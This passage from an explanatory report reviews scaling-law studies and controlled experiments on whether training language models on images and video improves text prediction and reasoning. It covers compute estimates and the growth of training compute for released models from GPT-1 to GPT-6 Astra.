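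These figures come from extending the curve as far as 15 quadrillion tokens, 30,000 times the largest amount in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes their runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts larger runs from smaller ones badly, and the errors grow with the gap in compute. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a newer formula on the same runs. When both were fitted to a limited selection of runs, the older formula's errors on the most distant runs were about six times as large as the newer one's. When both were fitted to the full set, the errors were similar. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, warn that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change a study's conclusions. The advice on dividing compute is therefore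 much better established than any prediction of the loss at 15 quadrillion tokens.

### Adding images and sound

All of these fits describe text. A formula for mixed data also needs a term for the effect that one kind of data has on learning another. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, estimated such a term from more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and computer code. For an equal mixture of two kinds, their formula is:

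L = ½ [L₁ + L₂] − C + A′/N^α′ + B′/(D₁ + D₂)^β′

L₁ and L₂ are the losses that separate models would have on each kind of data. C is the *synergy*, the largest reduction in loss possible from what the two kinds have in common. The last two terms measure *competition*, the loss added when both kinds share a limited model and a limited amount of training. When C is larger than the competition terms, the mixed model does better than the separate ones. For speech and text, the formula predicted that competition would disappear at about 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. A model the team trained at that size significantly outperformed the corresponding single-modality models.

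This supports the idea that mixing works better at larger scale. But *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that C is a constant. Even if more data removes the competition, the benefit cannot exceed C. The formula also averages two losses, so the benefit could come entirely from better speech prediction, with no improvement in text.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, tested whether mixed data changes the rate of improvement. They trained 457 models, mostly on captioned images and on web documents that combine text with images. The models could take in images but produce only text. Averaged over all the data, β was 0.335, which is between Hoffmann and colleagues' value and the re-fit. It was almost the same for captions, mixed documents and plain text. By this measure, models learn from mixed data with about the same diminishing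 returns as from text. Shukor and colleagues did not set out to measure how much the images improved the prediction of plain text.

A study from October 2026 did estimate that effect. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments on text, images and audio, with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters and up to 150 billion tokens. They kept the Hoffmann formula but replaced the number of tokens with an *effective* number:

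effective text tokens = text tokens × e^(v × h)

Here h is the images' share of the training mixture, and v measures how much they help with learning text. Audio has its own v and h, and a further factor discounts repeated data. A positive v would mean that images act like additional text, but v for images was −0.558, which means that they interfere. In the team's example, adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. Images also reduce the share of the model's parameters that is effectively available for text. Audio had almost no effect on text.

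If we apply this law to a corpus with 1,000 image tokens for every text token, the effective amount of text falls to 57 per cent of the real amount, and the effective size of the model falls to 63 per cent of its real size. Each of the two reducible terms in the text loss would rise by roughly a fifth. The law therefore predicts that increasing the data a thousandfold by adding only images would make a model slightly worse at text.

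No experiment came close to such a mixture, and the law failed in a milder case. Khandelwal and colleagues took a model trained on text alone and continued its training on a mixture with only 20 per cent text. The text loss jumped and did not settle, and the law mispredicted it. In their three tests on new runs, eight of nine predictions were within 2.6 per cent of the measured loss. That is accurate enough to plan a training run, but errors of that size would hide the whole benefit of a thousandfold increase in data, which is about 1.4 per cent of the loss according to the re-fitted text formula.

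The result also seems to conflict with Tong and colleagues' finding that video hardly affected text prediction. The studies used different material, which may explain the conflict. Khandelwal and colleagues trained on captioned images and left long video to future work. Tong and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the unusual language of captions, which video without captions doesn't contain. If they are right, the negative v may be due more to the captions than to the pictures. As for the reverse effect, text helped models understand images but made them worse at generating them.

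Khandelwal and colleagues also found that a second pass over the same images was worth 63 per cent as much as new images, the third 23 per cent and the fifth 3 per cent. However often a developer repeats a set of images, the total benefit never exceeds that of about two sets of new images. A thousandfold increase would therefore have to consist almost entirely of new material. Near-identical frames of a video may lose value in a similar way.

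### The compute that more data would need

Training Llama 3 8B on a thousand times more data would mean almost 1.9 million tokens per parameter, about 94,000 times the ratio that makes the best use of compute. To use the data well, a developer would also enlarge the model.

Researchers describe this balance with a second exponent, b, in the relation

best amount of data ∝ compute^b

If b is 0.5, 100 times the compute is best used on 10 times the data and a model 10 times as large. A thousandfold increase in data requires 1,000^(1/b) times the compute, if the model and data were balanced to begin with.

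For ordinary *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every token, Tong and colleagues found b = 0.53 for language and b = 0.63 for images. At those values, a balanced thousandfold increase in data takes about 460,000 times the compute for language (nearly 19 doublings) and about 58,000 times for images (nearly 16 doublings).

Because the exponent is higher for images, the need for image data grows faster with model size than the need for text. The best amount of data rises with model size to the power b/(1 − b), which is 1.13 for language and 1.70 for images. The ratio of image data to text data should therefore rise as N^0.57. Tong and colleagues calculate that this ratio is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at 1 trillion. If the 1-billion-parameter model did best with equal amounts of both, the trillion-parameter model would need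 51 image tokens for every text token. A developer would have to give the larger model too few images or spend a lot of compute on more text than it needs.

This shows that larger models need more visual data to predict images well, but not that more visual data, such as video, improves anything else. How much more they need depends on the model's design. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, so the model can have many more parameters without using more compute per token. With this design, Tong and colleagues found b = 0.59 for language and 0.64 for images. By the same calculation, the relative need for image data rises only about 5-fold at 100 billion active parameters and 10-fold at 1 trillion.

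Different exponents appear in other studies, including *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The table shows what each result implies for compute.

| Study and what the models predicted | b | Compute for 100 times the data | Compute for 1,000 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, text (first method) | 0.50 | 10,000 times | 1 million times |
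| Tong and colleagues, text, dense | 0.53 | 5,900 times | 460,000 times |
| Tong and colleagues, images, dense | 0.63 | 1,500 times | 58,000 times |
| Tong and colleagues, images, mixture of experts | 0.64 | 1,300 times | 49,000 times |
| Shukor and colleagues, mixed data, dense | 0.47 | 17,000 times | 2.2 million times |
| Shukor and colleagues, mixed data, mixture of experts | 0.66 | 1,100 times | 37,000 times |
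| Khandelwal and colleagues, text or images | 0.50 | 10,000 times | 1 million times |
| Wu and colleagues, text | 0.35 | 520,000 times | 370 million times |

The estimates for a thousandfold increase differ by a factor of 10,000. Some of the difference comes from how the teams counted. For example, Khandelwal and colleagues count all of a model's parameters, while Wu and colleagues count only those active for each token. The tasks also differ, because Tong and colleagues' models remove noise from images and Khandelwal and colleagues' models predict images token by token. Khandelwal and colleagues found the same exponent for text and images, which implies that the need for image data grows no faster than the need for text. The 14-fold and 51-fold figures are therefore best read as findings about one kind of model.

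Text prediction would improve more if a developer enlarged the model along with the data than if it added data alone. By Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, a balanced increase with a thousand times the data would expand Llama 3 8B to about 11 trillion parameters, and training would take 1.4 million times the compute. The loss would fall by 0.19 and perplexity by 17 per cent, with most of that improvement coming from the larger model.

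### What images cost in text performance

Wu and colleagues estimated how much more compute a model needs to stay equally good at text when images are added to its training data. They trained mixture-of-experts models on up to 250 billion text tokens, adding 10, 20 or 30 tokens of image-and-text data for every 100 tokens of text. For each mixture, they fitted a curve of text loss against the compute spent on text, then read off the compute needed to match a text-only model's loss.

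Suppose the text-only model takes 100 units of compute. According to the curve, adding 10 multimodal tokens for every 100 of text reduces the compute needed for text to 95.2 units. The multimodal tokens add a tenth of that, 9.5 units, so the total is 104.7, an increase of 4.7 per cent. With 20 multimodal tokens for every 100 of text, the total is 91.5 + 18.3 = 109.8, an increase of 9.8 per cent. With 30, it is 89.9 + 27.0 = 116.9, an increase of 16.9 per cent.

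The multimodal data replaced some of the text that training would otherwise have needed, which is a modest form of cross-modal transfer. But it took more compute to train on than it saved, so a developer who cared only about text loss, and had enough text, would do better to use all the compute on text. The saving also seems to level off. The first 10 multimodal tokens saved 4.8 units of text compute, the next 10 saved 3.7 and the last 10 saved 1.6.

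The paper cautions that the rule compares the best models along each fitted curve, so it doesn't guarantee the same text loss for a model of fixed size or one trained on a fixed amount of text. The claim about video also involves a much higher proportion of multimodal data. The paper's richest mixture had 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token, while a thousandfold corpus made up mostly of video would have about 1,000.

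### Why another kind of data might help

In *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)* (2021), Huang, Du and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, a learner that uses several modalities can make smaller errors than one that uses only some of them. This is because each modality gives a partial view of the same situation. For example, someone who hears a consonant over a bad telephone line may not know whether it was "b" or "g", but could tell if they also saw the speaker's lips.

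In that proof, the learner still has all the modalities when it is tested, unlike a model that learns from video and then answers a written question. Zhou Lu's *A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (2023) covers this harder case and shows that training on two modalities can help even with tasks that involve only one. For this to happen, the modalities must be connected closely enough for the learner to work out one from the other, and different enough for the second to make the task easier. A film of falling cups may meet both conditions for a question about falling cups, but it is hard to see how it would for a question about prime numbers.

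The proofs also describe what a learner could achieve, and ordinary training may fall short of that. Huang, Lin and colleagues proved in *Modality Competition* (2022) that a simplified network trained jointly on two modalities can learn one and neglect the other. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this competition may get worse with size, because language improves quickly at first and vision more slowly, so the two interfere in large models. But competition shrank as Aghajanyan and colleagues' speech-and-text model grew, which is evidence against a general rule that it worsens with size.

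*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) proposes that models trained on different data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, because all the data comes from the same world. Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they checked which other items each model treated as most similar. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more these matches overlapped with a vision model's, although the two had been trained separately.

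If that is right, training on text alone already moves a model towards much of what it could learn from pictures, and video would not add a separate body of knowledge. The proofs suggest the opposite, because in them the benefit comes from what the modalities do *not* share. Huh and colleagues still think that pictures should help language models, because both kinds of data are evidence about the same world and one can partly replace the other. The savings reported by Wu and colleagues are consistent with that view. If so, video would mainly help a model reach the same understanding with less text.

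The evidence for convergence is limited. The highest overlap in the Wikipedia test was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. The captions were also written to describe their pictures, which makes agreement more likely than it would be for film and philosophy. Huh and colleagues also raise the objection that one medium cannot always convey what another can. For example, a description cannot fully convey the sight of a solar eclipse, and a picture cannot convey the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech".

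Under the Hoffmann formula, training on video can lower a model's loss on text only by a limited amount. E depends on the text the model has to predict, so no training data can lower it. (A picture shown next to the text during the test could, because a caption is easier to guess when you can see what it describes.) If video acts like additional text, it can at most remove the data term, which various fits put between 0.03 and 0.08 for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Video could lower the loss further only by changing how well the model uses its parameters, which the formula treats as fixed.

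### Why a lower loss is not the same as insight

All of these results concern loss, which is an average over every token. Consider a medical article of 10,000 tokens that states one new idea in 20 of them. If a better model raises the probability of each of those 20 tokens from 1% to 50%, the average loss on the article falls by less than 0.008. Slightly better guesses at commas and surnames throughout the article could lower the loss by the same amount. A small fall in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do, but the formulas do not predict which abilities change.

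A model also lowers its loss by matching what people have already written. A model trained on the medical writing of 1854 would have lowered its loss by blaming cholera on foul air, and would have given a low probability to John Snow's explanation that contaminated water spread the disease. A scaling law fitted to the same writing could have accurately predicted how well a larger model would imitate the writers who blamed foul air, but not whether any model would come up with Snow's explanation.

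## Experiments that add images and video to a model's training

Researchers test how images and video change what a model can do by training several models that differ only in their data and giving them all the same tests. Three large studies from 2026 used this method and provide the most direct evidence on cross-modal transfer.

### What makes a comparison fair

Developers build most multimodal models by adding vision to an already trained language model. Tong and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the effects of the images from the effects of the earlier language training. In a controlled experiment, researchers therefore train every model from scratch with the same design and vary only the data.

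Suppose a researcher trains a *text-only* model on 500 billion tokens of text, and a *mixed* model on the same text plus 500 billion tokens of video. If the mixed model does better on a written test, that may be because of the video or because it had twice as much training. To find out which, the researcher needs an *extra-text* model, trained on 1 trillion tokens of text.

Comparing the mixed model with the text-only model holds the amount of text fixed, so it shows whether the video adds anything to that text or interferes with it. Comparing the mixed model with the extra-text model holds compute fixed, so it shows whether a developer gets more from adding video or from adding the same amount of text. A mixed model can outperform the text-only model and still do worse than the extra-text model.

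Most studies leave out the extra-text model. That is defensible if developers have used up all the good text, because nobody could then train such a model at full scale. Researchers should still train a model that reads the same 500 billion tokens twice, since a second pass also improves a model.

These experiments could add a placebo, as medical trials do, by training a model on text plus images that contain nothing worth learning, such as squares of a single colour. If these images improve the model's text prediction as much as real video does, the content of the video can't be the reason.

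### What images and video did to text prediction

Tong and colleagues trained a text-only model on 520 billion tokens of text, and several mixed models on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. Each model used 1.5 billion parameters per token. In one mixture, the multimodal data was all video without captions, or about 560,000 hours at the one frame a second they used. They measured perplexity on web text similar to the training data and on Notes, a less similar in-house collection.

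The mixture with video had the lowest perplexity of all the mixtures on both collections. It did slightly better than the text-only model on web text and slightly worse on Notes, so adding half a million hours of video barely changed how well the model predicted text. The mixture with captioned web images did worst on both collections. When the team compared three sets of captions, the two whose language was further from ordinary web text raised perplexity more.

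Even the direction of the effect depended on the model's design. In separate runs at 10²¹ operations, the mixed model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text and the text-only model 13.6. When the team repeated the comparison with mixture-of-experts models, the text-only model had the lower perplexity, at 12.0 compared with 12.3.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, includes something close to a placebo test. The team trained models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of images, and varied only how complex the images were. Compared with a model trained on the text alone, stock photographs raised text perplexity by 0.075 and video clips raised it by 0.052. Random noise lowered it by 0.183, and squares of a single colour lowered it by 0.211. (Perplexity in the paper's main runs is mostly between 15 and 20, so even the largest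 change is less than 1.5 per cent.)

Extra training steps don't explain the improvement, because a model that processed the images without learning from them did about as well as the text-only model. The team concludes that training on two kinds of data is somewhat beneficial in itself, but that complex images compete with text for the model's parameters. A blue square carries no information about physics or causality, so a small fall in text perplexity isn't evidence that a model has learned anything about the world from its images. The small improvement on web text that Tong and colleagues found with video may have been unrelated to what the videos showed.

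The team also tested which parts of the model should be shared between text and images. When text and images shared everything, the single-colour squares raised text perplexity by 0.272 instead of lowering it. The improvement of 0.211 came from a design with separate *feed-forward* layers, which process each token on its own, and shared *attention* layers, which let each token draw on the tokens before it. When the attention layers were separate too, the improvement shrank to 0.045. With nothing shared, text and images had almost no effect on each other, as one would expect of two separate models.

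The same paper comes close to supplying the missing extra-text model. The team trained a series of models on 1 trillion tokens each and varied the share that was text. The rest was captioned stock photographs, half used to teach the models to describe images and half to teach them to generate images. Every model then had a short period of further training, or *fine-tuning*, on questions about images.

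| Share of text | Text perplexity | Average on 11 language tests | Average on tests with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.27 | 41.9% | 32.7% |
| 30% | 16.73 | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| 50% | 15.98 | 46.6% | 37.0% |
| 70% | 15.68 | 47.0% | 38.1% |
| 90% | 15.48 | 48.1% | 35.8% |

A model trained on 500 billion tokens of text and 500 billion of images scored 46.6 per cent on the language tests, while one trained on 900 billion tokens of text and 100 billion of images scored 48.1 per cent. For language, training on unused text therefore works better than training on captioned photographs. But replacing 400 billion tokens of images with text raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points, and the series doesn't show whether the result would be similar with video.

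### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

More surprisingly, text helped these models understand pictures. The model trained on 90 per cent text did better on the tests with images than the model trained on 10 per cent text, although it had trained on only a ninth as much image data.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* measures how much training for one ability helps another, in each direction. The team trained a model on 50 billion tokens for one ability, then added between 12.5 billion and 200 billion tokens for another, and tested whether the original ability improved.

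| Data added | Effect on language | Effect on understanding images | Effect on generating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | | Better | Better |
| Images to describe | Slightly worse | | Better |
| Images to generate | No clear change | No clear change | |

Predicting the next frame of a video is a form of image generation, so the bottom row is the most relevant to the claim that video would improve a model's thinking. Even 200 billion tokens of image generation, four times the original text, changed the language scores only slightly, in both directions. The team got the same pattern with three other ways of turning images into tokens. The images were all stills, though, and the paper leaves video and sound to future work. Like Tong and colleagues, it attributes the slight harm from training on image description mostly to the language of captions.

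In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of text help vision. They built 16 language models with 3 billion parameters each, training each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as law, medicine, computer code or writing about food. They then connected each model to the same *vision encoder*, a separate network that turns pictures into numbers a language model can use. All 16 had the same short training on a million captioned pictures, followed by 3.5 million example instructions, about 2 million of which included an image.

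The models then differed considerably in how well they handled pictures. The best ones were trained on code, mathematics, academic papers, or writing about art and food, and all scored above 42 per cent on questions about counting, depth and position. Writing about food may have helped because it describes how things look. Code and mathematics mostly don't, so they probably helped by teaching the models to reason. More than 100 experiments supported this distinction between the two kinds of text. A small amount of text about the visible world was important, but its benefit soon levelled off, while larger shares of reasoning text kept improving visual reasoning. Perception depended more on the vision encoder and training with images.

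A model can evidently learn part of what it needs for visual reasoning without any visual data. This weakens the argument that text leaves out most of the world's structure, at least for the kinds of structure these questions cover. It also fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which models trained on different data develop similar representations.

Some of the asymmetry could come from the tests. A model can guess the answer to a question such as "What colour is the fire engine?" without seeing the picture, so it can score better on tests with images just by getting better at language. Han and colleagues use training without images to expose such shortcuts. But *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that additional text also reduced a model's errors when it generated images with no written prompt. That task has no question to guess from, so text must also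 help with vision itself.

### Concepts learned through one task only

In real data, the same concept appears in many places, which makes it hard to trace how a model learned it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* therefore used artificial scenes of simple objects, such as cubes and spheres, so that the researchers could control exactly what each model was trained on. In one run, they removed everything yellow from the images that the model learned to generate but left it in the captions and questions that taught the model to understand images. They then asked the model to draw something yellow. In other runs, they removed the concept from the captions and questions instead, and tested whether the model could answer questions about it.

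Learning to understand colours and shapes did not help a model draw them. A model that could answer questions about yellow objects drew them no better than a model that had never encountered yellow. Understanding did help with drawing for size, number and position. For example, a model that had learned about groups of four or more objects only from captions and questions drew such groups better than a model with no experience of them. Learning to generate images did not help a model answer questions about colour or shape. It hardly helped with size or position, and helped only slightly with number.

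This suggests that a model trained on video could become good at predicting what things look like without being able to use that knowledge to answer questions. But the team also found that some of the knowledge was dormant. When they fine-tuned the models on data that included the missing colour or shape, those that could already generate it learned to answer questions about it much faster. Their accuracy, averaged over fine-tuning, was 13 to 27 percentage points higher than that of models that had no earlier training on it.

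This experiment is probably the best evidence that video could teach a model more than its test scores show. If the result holds for richer data, a model trained on vast amounts of video might need only a little further training to put what it had learned into words. So far the evidence covers a few colours and shapes. The questions were also about pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that unexpressed visual knowledge can help with a problem stated only in text.

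The study used only 100 prompts or questions per concept, which leaves a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. That sample is large enough to establish the failures with colour and shape, where accuracy fell sharply, but not the slight benefit with number. The team also used the same random starting point for training in every experiment. This makes the experiments easier to compare, but nobody knows how much the results would vary with a different starting point.

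### Tasks that video improved

Video did help with some visual tasks. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of either video, captioned images or plain text. The others all beat the first model, despite training on only a fifth as much question data.

Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the comparison is fair in one important respect. It shows that varied data can help more than extra practice at the task itself. But plain text also worked, so the result is better evidence for variety than for any benefit specific to video.

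The effect of video was clearer in a navigation test. The model received four frames from a robot's camera and a written movement command, and had to predict what the camera would see next. To plan a route to a place shown in a photograph, a program sampled possible sequences of movements, had the model predict the final view from each, and chose the sequence whose predicted view best matched the photograph. Tong and colleagues then measured how far the planned route was from the correct one.

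One series of experiments started with 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Doubling this to 100 billion made the model's routes moderately more accurate, but adding 50 billion tokens of another kind of data instead helped more, and ordinary video without captions helped most. In another series, every model trained on 200 billion tokens, and only the share of navigation data varied. A share of 1 per cent, or about 2 billion tokens, was enough for competitive results, and larger shares added very little.

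This partly answers the objection that ordinary video doesn't include the commands that caused what it shows. If a model can learn how scenes change from ordinary footage, it may need only a small amount of data that pairs commands with results. But navigation is an easy case, because the whole view shifts in a regular way when a robot turns left, and any film shot with a moving camera contains similar shifts. Folding a shirt, by contrast, involves forces that a camera doesn't record.

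These models also benefited from text that the token counts leave out. In their default set-up, Tong and colleagues passed every frame through SigLIP 2, a vision encoder trained on captioned images, so some of what looks like learning from video may come from captions. Their finding about text prediction doesn't depend on this, because it also held when they trained on raw pixels. The mixed model predicted text slightly better with raw pixels than with any of the encoders.

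### Mazes and maps described in words

The strongest sign that pictures can improve reasoning in text comes from Wu and colleagues. They trained each of their models on 250 billion tokens of text. Besides measuring loss, they gave the models 16 written tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming, common sense and logic. They used no ready-made vision encoder, so the models got no indirect help from captions that another network had been trained on.

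One of the tests, SpatialEval, has puzzles about mazes and maps that the model has to solve from a written description alone. Wu and colleagues report that models trained with images did consistently better on these puzzles than text-only models. They also found that the advantage grew with model size, from almost nothing in models that use 71 million or 128 million parameters per token to a clear lead at 3 billion.

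The appendix gives the largest models' scores at regular checkpoints during training. The table below shows their final scores and, for the spatial puzzles, the average over the last three checkpoints.

| Multimodal tokens added | Average of all 16 tests | Spatial puzzles, final score | Spatial puzzles, last three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 36.0 | 38.1 |
| 25 billion | 45.5 | 39.3 | 39.2 |
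| 50 billion | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.3 |
| 75 billion | 46.0 | 41.4 | 42.2 |

At the end of training, the model with the most images was 5.5 points ahead of the text-only model on the spatial puzzles. But the text-only model had scored 40.3 one checkpoint earlier, only 1.1 points below the other model's final score. Averaging over three checkpoints reduces such swings and leaves a lead of about 4 points. On these averages, however, the model with 50 billion multimodal tokens does worse than the text-only model. If images taught these models to reason about space, we would expect scores to rise more steadily with the number of images.

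Scores on tests with no obvious connection to pictures changed just as much. The model trained with the most images scored 5.6 points higher than the text-only model on MBPP+, a test of writing short Python programs, but 4.1 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Images may have made these models better at spatial puzzles, but changes of this size also occur for other reasons.

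The average over all 16 tests rose by 1.3 points, but there was no model trained on extra text for comparison. The text-only model had gained the same 1.3 points between 200 billion and 250 billion tokens of text, and it might well have caught up with the mixed model if it had gone on to 325 billion. The multimodal data also included text, in captions and in web documents with pictures, and Wu and colleagues trained their models to predict only the text. A written description of a route beside a map could have taught a model about space even without the map. Training another model on the same documents with the pictures removed would test this.

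These puzzles test the claim about insight more directly than perplexity does, because a model can't recall the path through a maze it has never encountered. But the designers know the answer to every puzzle and the rules of a maze are familiar, so solving one takes skill rather than insight.

### Scientific papers read as pictures

Another way to add images is to train on pictures of document pages instead of converting them to plain text. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained two sets of models on the same collection of scientific PDFs. One set used the extracted text, about 80 billion tokens. The other used images of the pages with the blank areas removed, about 20 billion image tokens. These models learned to predict each patch of a page from the patches before it. Both sets also trained on the same 100 billion or so tokens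 of other text.

In this design, the models being compared train on the same documents rather than the same number of tokens, a control that the other experiments lack. If the models trained on page images do better, the reason can't be that they saw more content. The team continued training four existing models from the Qwen and Llama families instead of starting from scratch, and then fine-tuned each on the same examples. The table shows the results for two of them on written tests without images.

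| Test | Qwen 3.5: papers as text | Qwen 3.5: papers as images | Llama 3.1: papers as text | Llama 3.1: papers as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 83.9 | 85.1 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76.2 | 79.3 | 43.9 | 47.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.6 | 90.2 | 23.7 | 24.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.7 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

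The page images did better in all 16 comparisons, across four models and four tests. Most of the differences are small. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so Qwen 3.5's gain of 3 points is about six questions. The consistency is more convincing than any single score, although the 16 comparisons are not independent, because they are all based on the same documents.

Here, unlike in most of the results for text, learning from images improved answers to written questions. It is less clear what the models gained from the images. Text extraction can garble an equation or lose a diagram, so the gap may be partly due to damaged text, in which case a better extraction program would narrow it. The two sets of models also learned differently, one by predicting words and the other by predicting patches. On a separate group of tests with images, Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains on material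 full of figures, equations and tables, and almost none where plain text dominated. This supports their view that the layout and figures carry useful information.

Each page of a scientific paper was made to explain something, and whoever drew its diagrams already selected what matters, unlike in footage of a street or a laboratory. The experiment therefore gives developers a good reason to use the figures in the documents they already have, but a much weaker reason to expect the same benefit from ordinary video. The team says it is an open question whether the method would work with natural images or video.

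### Whether transfer would grow with scale

Someone who expects a great deal from multimodal data could object that these experiments are too small to test the claim. Wu and colleagues' models used at most 3 billion parameters per token, and Tong and colleagues trained their main models on about 1 trillion tokens, one-thirtieth of a current training corpus. The most image-heavy mixture in these studies had nine image tokens for every text token, compared with about 1,000 in the claim. An effect too small to detect under these conditions could become important in a much larger model.

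If text and images compete for a limited number of parameters, a larger model has more room for both, so the benefits of combining them could start to outweigh the drawbacks. Aghajanyan and colleagues observed a similar effect with speech and text, which competed less as models grew. The growing lead of larger models on Wu and colleagues' spatial puzzles is also consistent with this. In an appendix, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* suggests that a very large model might even use its ability to generate images as an internal simulator, to work out what would happen in a physical situation before it answers. The paper presents this as an untested possibility.

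Other results count against the idea. Tong and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models had many more parameters in total than their dense models, so competition should have been weaker. Yet images were associated with slightly better text prediction in the dense models and slightly worse text prediction in the mixture-of-experts models. The lead on the spatial puzzles comes from a single series of models, with large swings between checkpoints. In the experiments at the scale of a child's experience, images helped mainly when a model had very little text.

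In its largest runs, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trained models with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them used for each token, on 2 trillion tokens. Raising the share of text from 50 to 70 per cent, while keeping images to describe at 25 per cent and cutting images to generate from 25 to 5 per cent, improved the average language-test score from 52.9 to 54.3 per cent. Scores for understanding images also rose. This confirms that text helps both abilities, but the runs can't show whether images help language, because none of them was text-only.

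One result from these runs does favour training on images from the start. The team gave one model no images for the first 60 per cent of its training, then gave it as much image data in the remaining time as another model received throughout. The model with delayed images scored 51.8 per cent on the language tests, compared with 52.9 per cent for the other. In smaller models that started with text alone, the parts that process images were less active, and the models directed less attention to the images. Experiments that add video to a finished language model may therefore underestimate how much video can help.

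A team could test the objection about scale by training text-only, mixed and extra-text models at four or five sizes, keeping each model's data mixture the same at every size, and checking whether the mixed model's lead over the extra-text model grows with size. It would have to repeat each run with several random starting points, because the differences reported so far are often no larger than the changes between two checkpoints of one model. Training a placebo model at each size would show whether the lead depends on what the videos contain.

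The choice of tests would matter as much as the size of the models. A model could get better at predicting text, answering set questions, generating pictures and planning routes without producing any new ideas. To test for insight as well, the team would need experts to judge each model's ideas without knowing which model had been trained on the videos.

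## What released models show about more data

AI companies have already run an uncontrolled version of the experiment. Since 2018 they have increased their training data more than ten-thousandfold and their compute by far more, and outsiders have tested each new model. The results show how much the models improved, but much less clearly why, because the companies also changed many other things.

### Fifty million times more calculation

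In October 2026, the New York Times published figures for the number of calculations used to train OpenAI's GPT models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats them, giving 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, about 50 million times as many. He traces the numbers to estimates by Epoch AI. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, so outsiders can't check the Astra figure against a published one.

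The table lists each model's training compute and, where the developer has made it public, the amount of training text. The compute figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 come from Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* Those for GPT-3, Chinchilla, Llama 3 and Qwen3 come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens of training text | Operations |
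|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 0.12 billion | about 1 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | about 10 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | undisclosed | undisclosed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
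| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | undisclosed | undisclosed | nearly 10²⁷ |

A model's training compute is a poor guide to how much data it was trained on. Qwen3 was trained on more than twice as much text as Llama 3 405B but took about an eighth of the compute, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses few of its parameters on each token. If Astra was trained on tens of trillions of tokens, as other large models are, OpenAI's training data has grown perhaps 30,000-fold since GPT-1, while its training compute has grown 50-million-fold.

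Growth in training compute has also slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each generation. The table shows increases of roughly 130-fold, 140-fold and 70-fold for the steps up to GPT-4. Over the two generations from GPT-4 to GPT-6, compute grew less than fiftyfold.

A shortage of chips explains part of this. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 of the specialized chips called GPUs at the start of 2025. Repeating GPT-4's pretraining at a hundred times the scale would have taken about 800,000 GPUs for months. Josh You thought a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 GPUs, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000, according to PC Gamer. Newer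 chips or a longer run could explain the difference, or the estimate of nearly 10²⁷ operations could be too high.

### What the earlier increases bought

Training text grew about 1,500-fold between GPT-2 and Llama 3, and this growth was accompanied by a very large improvement in ability. GPT-2 could write a fluent paragraph but soon drifted off topic, whereas Llama 3 could hold a conversation, write working programs and pass university exams.

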